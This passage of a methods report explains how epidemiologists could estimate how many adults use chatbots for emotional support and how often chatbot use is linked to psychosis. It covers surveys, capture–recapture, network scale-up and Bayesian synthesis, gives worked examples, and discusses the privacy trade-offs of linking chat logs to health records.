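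The design of existing trials, as well as their size, makes them poorly suited to finding severe harm. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. Luettgau and colleagues used software to remove potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one message containing such advice. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. That is far less than the use recorded in published logs of people who sent chatbots thousands of messages as their delusions grew.

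### Designs that could detect rare harms

A **cohort study** follows users and non-users over time without assigning anyone to either group. Half a million people in each group would be feasible in a country whose health records cover nearly everyone. Researchers would need each person's history of illness and distress, and, with consent, their chatbot logs, because psychiatric notes leave out most chatbot use. Subtle symptoms often precede a first psychotic episode by months and may lead someone to a chatbot, so the analysis should count only use that began well before the illness. Even then, users might differ from non-users in ways nobody had recorded.

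In a **self-controlled study**, each person serves as their own comparison, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same over the period, such as family history. Suppose researchers find 300 people who had a psychotic episode during a year and had each used a chatbot heavily on 60 of its 365 days. If the timing were unrelated to heavy use, about 49 episodes would begin on those days. If 90 did, the rate on heavy-use days would be

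(90 ÷ 60) ÷ (210 ÷ 305) = 2.2

times the rate on other days. This needs only 300 cases instead of a million participants. But someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a great deal, so the illness could cause the heavy use. Researchers could check whether use had risen before the first symptoms, using the dates of messages and relatives' accounts.

Studying product changes avoids that problem when their timing is unrelated to users' health. If a company released a more flattering model in some regions a few months before others, researchers could compare how psychiatric emergencies changed in the two groups of regions. Suppose emergencies rose from 40 to 48 per 100,000 people where the model was available and from 38 to 43 where it was not. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 8 − 5, or 3 per 100,000. This **difference-in-differences** estimate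 assumes that emergencies would have risen equally in both groups without the new model.

A company could make that assumption more likely to hold by choosing at random which regions or accounts receive a change first. Doing this with a feature it believed to be dangerous would be unethical, but it could do so with a new safeguard that can't reach everyone at once. The result would measure the effect of that safeguard, not of chatbots as a whole. The company would know who had received the safeguard and when, but it would need a health service to find out which of those people had been admitted to hospital.

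## Combining sources into one estimate

Every source on chatbot use has flaws. Combining several can give a better estimate than any one alone, depending on why each is wrong.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose two opt-in polls each find that 25% of adults use a chatbot for support. If members of both panels are unusually keen on new software, both results could be ten points too high, and their agreement would reflect only a shared fault. If each poll has a typical error of *e*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two polls has a typical error of

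*e* × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2).

If two polls each have a typical error of ten points, averaging them reduces the error to 7.1 points when their errors are unrelated, but only to 9.7 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

**Triangulation** means comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out criteria for using it to study the causes of disease, and the same reasoning applies to counting users. The approaches must address the same question, and researchers should state the main biases of each and, where possible, their direction. Several statistical analyses of one dataset do not qualify, because they all share its errors.

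Sources with opposite biases are especially useful. Suppose an opt-in panel, which probably overstates use, finds 16%, while face-to-face interviews, in which people may hide their use, find 15%. If the panel does overstate use and the interviews do understate it, the true figure is between 15% and 16%.

Much of the apparent agreement about chatbots does not meet these criteria. Refoua and colleagues describe "converging evidence" of rapid adoption, but their examples include the *Harvard Business Review* ranking and consumer polls with figures from 24% to 54%. Bodner and colleagues' estimate of 27% already includes KFF's poll, so the poll is not independent confirmation of it. The two reviews also give different figures, 28% and 47%, for what appears to be the same Australian survey. One may be a share of everyone surveyed and the other a share of AI users, so anyone combining such results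 needs to check the original studies.

### The multiplier method

Epidemiologists have several ways to estimate the size of groups that surveys tend to miss, such as people who inject drugs. The simplest is the **multiplier method**:

*N* = *r* ÷ *p*,

where *r* is a count of group members who received some service or object, and *p* is the share of the whole group who received it, usually taken from a survey. In *Population size estimation of transgender women and men in Bhutan*, outreach workers handed out a distinctive key chain, and a survey two weeks later asked people whether they had received one. *Exploration of the population size of men who have sex with men* used the number of men registered on an app as its count.

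A chatbot company could provide a similar count. Suppose it shows an unusual banner to 300 residents of the invented town while they are discussing their distress. In a survey, 25% of the people who use chatbots for support say they saw the banner. The estimated number of people who use chatbots for support is then 300 ÷ 0.25 = 1,200, which matches the true number.

The count and the survey must cover the same people, and respondents must remember correctly. If only 15% recalled the banner because some respondents had forgotten it, the estimate would be 2,000. If the company had also shown it to 100 people who were writing fiction about distress, *r* would be 400 and the estimate 1,600.

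### Capture–recapture with two lists of harmed people

**Capture–recapture** uses the overlap between incomplete lists. If two lists are independent, the share of people on list B who also appear on list A should equal the share of the whole group on list A. This gives

*N* = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both.

Suppose chatbots have seriously harmed 1,000 people in a region. A support group's register contains 100 of them, and hospital notes identify 200. If the lists are independent, the register should include a tenth of the hospital's cases, or 20 people. The estimated total is 100 × 200 ÷ 20 = 1,000.

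The method assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, that everyone in the group is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that nobody joins or leaves the group during the study. It also assumes that every entry is a true case and that researchers match names correctly. All of these assumptions could fail for chatbot harm.

| What happens | Register | Hospital | Both | Estimate |
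|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 100 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 |
| News coverage sends 30 more hospital patients to the group | 130 | 200 | 50 | 520 |
| The lists reach mostly separate groups | 100 | 200 | 5 | 4,000 |
| The register accepts 30 false cases | 130 | 200 | 20 | 1,300 |
| Researchers miss five matches | 100 | 200 | 15 | 1,333 |

News coverage makes the estimate less accurate even though it adds true cases to the register. Families of hospital patients read about a lawsuit and contact the support group, so more cases appear on both the hospital's list and the group's, and the two lists together look nearly complete.

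The estimate is too high when the lists reach different people. The group may hear mainly from people who recovered at home, while the hospital treats people who don't believe they are ill and would never contact a support group. If no one were on both lists, the formula would give no estimate. Each false case on the register also adds ten people to the estimate, because the formula counts it as evidence of many more cases that neither list has found.

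With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some links between them. People on at least one of three lists fall into seven groups, depending on which lists they are on. A statistical model uses the sizes of these groups to estimate the size of an eighth, the people on none of the lists. But different models can fit the same data and give different estimates for that group. Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015), in *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, used lists from drug treatment, a needle exchange and a criminal justice team in Bristol, which together included 2,450 people who injected drugs. Five models fitted the data equally well, with estimates from 2,740 to 6,890.

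One problem was that the criminal justice team referred people to treatment, much as a journalist might refer someone to a chatbot support group. Jones and colleagues removed those referrals, along with long-term patients, who were less likely to appear on the other lists. They then added figures on drug-related deaths and the usual death rate among people who inject drugs, which together give a separate multiplier estimate. Their final estimate was 2,770, with a range of 2,570 to 3,110.

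### Opioid use disorder in Massachusetts

Joshua Barocas and colleagues used capture–recapture to estimate how many people in Massachusetts had opioid use disorder, which people may hide or never seek treatment for. They linked individuals' state records and counted how often people appeared in more than one source. The 2015 records identified 119,160 people, but the estimated total was more than 275,000, or 4.6% of residents over the age of 11, so the records had missed more than half (Boston University School of Public Health, *Nearly 1 in 20 Massachusetts Residents Has Opioid Use Disorder*, 2018).

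*Massachusetts Prevalence of Opioid Use Disorder Estimation Revisited* (Wang, Doogan and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods of estimating the share of residents aged 18 to 64 with the disorder. Capture–recapture gave 4.62%, and a multiplier based on death rates gave 4.29%. A national household survey had found only 1.2% among people aged 12 and over, probably because it relied on self-reported opioid use and left out people in institutions. The agreement between the two higher estimates is encouraging, but both used the same state database, so a mistake about who had the disorder could have affected both.

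The 95% confidence interval for the 2015 capture–recapture estimate was narrow, from 4.59% to 4.64%. Yet a later study of the same age group, *Intersectional inequities and longitudinal prevalence estimates of opioid use disorder in Massachusetts*, estimated prevalence at 5.47% in 2014. Such intervals account for chance but not for the choice of lists, definitions or model.

The definition of a case can matter most. *A comparative analysis of methodological practices used in capture–recapture population size estimation* (Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to New York State's 2020 records in eight ways and got results from 4.6% to 9.9%. One definition, adapted from the Massachusetts study, could count a person after a single overdose, while the other required stronger evidence, such as a diagnosis or repeated overdoses.

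Without referrals and death records, the looser definition added about 9,200 people to the lists but 258,000 to the estimated total. Some of the added people had probably overdosed without having the disorder. A loose definition of chatbot harm could inflate an estimate in the same way.

Researchers have also used the Massachusetts results to correct surveys elsewhere. *Estimated Reductions in Opioid Overdose Deaths With Sustainment of Public Health Interventions* multiplied other states' survey figures by 5.42, the ratio between the capture–recapture and survey estimates in Massachusetts. Another study used a multiplier of 4.5 and estimated that 345,730 people in New York had the disorder in 2019, but Bradley, Nguyen and colleagues estimated 648,026 for 2020 from the state's own records. It would be just as risky to correct polls in other countries by however much one opt-in poll exaggerates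 chatbot use.

### Asking people about those they know

The **network scale-up method** asks a random sample of people how many members of a hidden group they know. The formula is

*N* = (reported connections to the group ÷ all connections) × population.

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives the example of respondents who have 100,000 connections in total, 5,000 of them to people who inject drugs, so the estimate is that 5% of the population injects drugs. Researchers work out the total number of connections by asking respondents how many people they know in groups of known size, such as widowers or doctors.

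The basic method assumes that people form social ties at random, know whether their acquaintances belong to the group, and recall them accurately. The second assumption is a serious problem for chatbot use, since *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that most young users had told nobody. Suppose 500 of the town's residents are surveyed and each knows 100 others, and 6,000 of these 50,000 connections are to people who use a chatbot for support. If respondents know about the chatbot use in only 5% of those 6,000 connections, they will report 300, and the estimate will be 60 users instead of 1,200.

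Researchers can correct this by asking users how many of their acquaintances know about their use. In Feehan and Salganik's version, an interviewer might ask someone who injects drugs how many widowers they know, and how many of those widowers know about the drug use. If such interviews in the town gave the true figure of 5%, dividing 60 by 0.05 would give 1,200. An answer of 4% would give 1,500, so an error of one percentage point would raise the estimate by 25%.

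The method may work better for severe harm, because relatives and friends can report someone who is too ill to answer a survey. In the town, where ten residents had psychosis that worsened while using a chatbot, 1,000 respondents with 100 connections each would have about 100 connections in total to those ten people. But if 40 careless respondents each claimed to know five such people, they would add 200 false reports and triple the estimate. Friends also can't tell whether the chatbot was the cause.

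### Bayesian synthesis

Health agencies often have several estimates and need one number. In Fellows, Corcoran and McIntyre (2024), *Triangulating Truth and Reaching Consensus on Population Size, Prevalence, and More*, the authors describe a Bayesian model, which starts with a plausible range for the answer and updates it with each study. Leaving that starting range aside, each study has a weight of

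1 ÷ [(*σ* ÷ *c*)² + *τ*²].

Here *σ* is the study's standard error. Experts choose *c*, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and lower scores increase the assumed error. The last term, *τ*, allows for disagreement between studies that the scores do not explain.

Suppose a random-sample poll gives an estimate of 16% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and a larger opt-in poll gives 35% with a standard error of 1.1 points. If experts have full confidence in both polls and *τ* is zero, the combined estimate is 28%. If they instead give the opt-in poll a score of 0.2, its assumed standard error rises to 5.5 points and the combined estimate falls to 17%.

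The scores make the experts' judgements visible, so others can test different ones. But a low score reduces a study's influence without correcting its bias. If every poll in the model overstated use, the combined estimate would be too high. *A Bayesian Multi‐State Data Integration Approach for Estimating County‐Level Prevalence* adjusts for a similar problem, the known undercount in the national drug survey. Doing this for chatbots requires some idea of the direction and size of each bias.

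### An estimate for American adults

The aim is to estimate the share of American adults who, in the year to early 2026, talked to a general-purpose chatbot about their own distress, symptoms, coping or emotional problems. The best starting points are KFF's 16% and the one in ten reported by the Pew Research Center (2026), because both organisations recruited respondents mainly at random. KFF's question was probably broader than this definition, and Pew's was probably narrower.

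The adjustments below are judgements, expressed in percentage points.

| Reason for adjustment | KFF | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 16 | 10 |
| Counted AI tools that aren't chatbots | −3 to 0 | 0 |
| Left out questions about symptoms and coping | 0 | +2 to +6 |
| Left out people who had stopped | 0 | 0 to +2 |
| Chatbot users were more likely to respond | −3 to 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Careless or false answers | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 |
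| Forgotten or concealed use | 0 to +3 | 0 to +2 |
| Result with the middle of each range | 14 | 14.5 |

The largest adjustment to Pew's figure is based on a seven-point gap in KFF's poll between the share of adults who had talked through personal concerns and the share who had sought any mental health information or advice. The adjustment is two to six points, rather than the full seven, because some of the people in that gap may only have read AI summaries. The estimate also allows for bias in who responded to KFF's poll, assuming the resulting error is no larger than vaccination surveys of similar size and quality would suggest.

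The two adjusted results agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because part of Pew's adjustment depends on KFF's data, and people who use chatbots may have been more willing to answer both polls.

If the errors, including sampling error, are unrelated, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a margin of about four points for KFF and three for Pew. A reasonable estimate is therefore 14% (range 10% to 18%), or 38 million people (27 to 49 million) out of roughly 270 million adults. If every error in KFF's poll ran in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 6% or as high as 22%.

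Surveys about health in general offer a rough check. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, twice the share who had used AI for their mental health. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in which a quarter used AI for physical or mental health information. If the same ratio held in Gallup's survey, about 12.5% of adults would have used AI for mental health.

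ChatGPT's logs offer a more independent check because they do not depend on who answers a survey. The message figures suggest that 5% to 12% of weekly users discuss relationships and feelings. If 35% of American adults use a chatbot in a given week, those users would make up 1.8% to 4.2% of adults. The 35% is a guess between Pew's figures for daily use and for any use.

To compare this with the survey estimate, we need to know what share of the year's users are active in any one week. The frequencies young people reported in RAND's survey suggest about a quarter, assuming that monthly users are active one week in four and rarer users one week in 26. An annual figure of 14% of adults then implies 3.6% in a given week, which is within the range from the logs. The annual range of 10% to 18% implies a weekly range of 2.5% to 4.6%, which overlaps most of the range from the logs.

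This check is too rough to distinguish 12% from 16%, because it relies on worldwide messages and young Americans' habits, and the log category excludes some questions about symptoms. But it makes the highest poll results hard to believe. George Mason University's 53.6% would imply nearly 14% of adults in a given week. Ueda and colleagues found 35.2% for a typical week in a younger sample, which is more than eight times the top of the range from the logs.

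The estimate will also go out of date quickly. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's finding that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. If growth continued at that rate and the same proportion of users sought support, the estimate would rise from 14% in early 2026 to about 16% by December.

### Why the same approach fails for serious harm

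Now suppose we want the yearly number of American adults whose psychosis began or worsened because of a chatbot. The available figures differ enormously.

| Source | What it counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Health UK's poll | Adults who said a chatbot triggered or worsened psychotic symptoms | About 4,100 adults |
| OpenAI's estimate | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week | 70 weekly users |
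| Danish psychiatric notes | Patients with delusions linked to chatbot use over almost three years | 20 patients |
| Vanderbilt's records | Patients with documented psychosis-worsening use over more than three years | 13 patients |
| The Human Line Project | Accounts that described delusions | Unknown |

These sources do not meet Lawlor and colleagues' requirement that each approach address the same question, so averaging their rates would be meaningless.

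Adjusting them does not help much either. Each adjustment changed the estimates of chatbot use by a few percentage points. For the Danish notes, the earlier calculation gave rates of harm among chatbot users from 0.014% to 7%, depending on the assumptions about chatbot use, recording and cause.

The background rate of an illness is an upper limit on the new cases chatbots could be causing. About 27 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, so chatbots can't be causing more than that. Even five per 100,000 would be nearly a fifth of all first episodes, and a health service that recorded every first episode might notice a rise of that size. But the limit doesn't cover relapses, and we can't use it to work out how far below it the true figure is.

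Capture–recapture needs two lists from the same population, and the Human Line Project's accounts and the Danish notes do not provide them. Some of the project's members may also be among the 19 people Moore and colleagues studied, but that overlap would come partly from referral, as it did in Bristol.

### Making the sources comparable

The easiest improvement would be for pollsters to agree on wording. They could all ask whether, in the past 12 months, a person had talked to a chatbot about their own distress, symptoms or emotional problems, and then in how many of the past four weeks they had done so. Each pollster could keep its old question for a random half of its sample so that its results could still be compared with earlier polls. Bodner and colleagues call for agreed definitions of mental health support and of meaningful engagement. They warn that a failure to agree on basic measures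 damaged the credibility of mental health apps.

Companies that publish the share of users seeking support, ideally for each country, would need to measure their classifier's error rate separately for a week, a month and a year. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of users who weren't seeking support each week, and these errors were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag 23% of them at least once in a year (1 − 0.995⁵²). A weekly specificity of 99.5% would therefore be of little use for correcting the yearly figure.

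Researchers also need a consistent way to classify conversations from different companies. Moore and colleagues have released their codebook and an open-source tool for applying it to chat logs. They designed the codebook to describe delusional conversations rather than diagnose illness, so anyone using it to count cases would first have to test it on ordinary users' conversations.

Clinicians could supply the missing hospital denominator by asking every new patient about chatbot use. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports that RAND's survey researchers recommended asking patients routinely. If a hospital asked 2,000 patients and 600 said they used chatbots, it could compare how those 600 fared with the other 1,400. Some patients would still conceal their use, but the hospital would no longer count only the cases that happened to alarm its staff.

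A regular monitoring programme could combine these sources. A survey repeated twice a year with the same wording would measure use, monthly company figures would show changes between surveys, and a fixed group of hospitals would ask patients about chatbot use at admission. If one source changed suddenly, researchers would check the others before concluding that harm had increased.

### Linking chat logs to health records

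None of this would reliably show whether people who use chatbots in a particular way later become ill more often. To find that out, researchers would need to link conversations to health records with users' consent. Linking records on a large scale is possible. *Projected Estimates of Opioid Mortality After Community-Level Interventions* describes a Massachusetts state database that joins records from more than 16 agencies and covers about 97% of residents.

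New York's opioid study suggests a way to link chatbot use to hospital records. Each record in the study carried a code based on the person's name, sex and date of birth, and the researchers analysed the linked data without identifying details. A chatbot company could create similar codes for users who agreed, and send an independent body only the codes and the dates of the weeks in which each user had discussed their mental health. That body could match the codes with hospital admissions and give researchers the linked records. Because chatbot accounts often lack a real name or date of birth, participants would have to provide these when they consented.

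Anthropic's pilot, in which outside groups received aggregate results about Claude conversations, protects privacy more simply, but aggregate results can't be matched to admissions.

The need for consent would limit what linkage could achieve. In the study of Character.AI users, 21% of those surveyed donated their chats. If the same share of a million users agreed to linkage, the 210,000 participants would have about 57 first episodes of psychosis a year at the usual rate. Chance would often move that number by seven or eight, so the study could easily miss a 10% rise. Participants might also be less ill, or less secretive, than users who refused.

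Privacy is a serious objection. Bodner and colleagues found three surveys in which 37% to 77% of respondents were worried about privacy and security. Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know, and some might stop, or hide suicidal thoughts, if they believed a health service could see the record. Insurers, employers or opposing lawyers might seek access to a linked database. Conversations also contain details about partners, parents and children who never agreed to take part.

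Even with names removed, a neighbour could recognise someone in a town with only ten cases from their age, sex and month of admission. Researchers could withhold figures for small groups. They could also keep the text of conversations out of the database, but then they could not check what a chatbot had said. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to give valid consent, so companies would have to ask people while they are well and make it easy to withdraw.

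These risks are a good reason not to link records just to count users, which better surveys and company totals could do. The case for linking them is stronger for severe illness, because surveys and chat logs cannot show who was later admitted to hospital.
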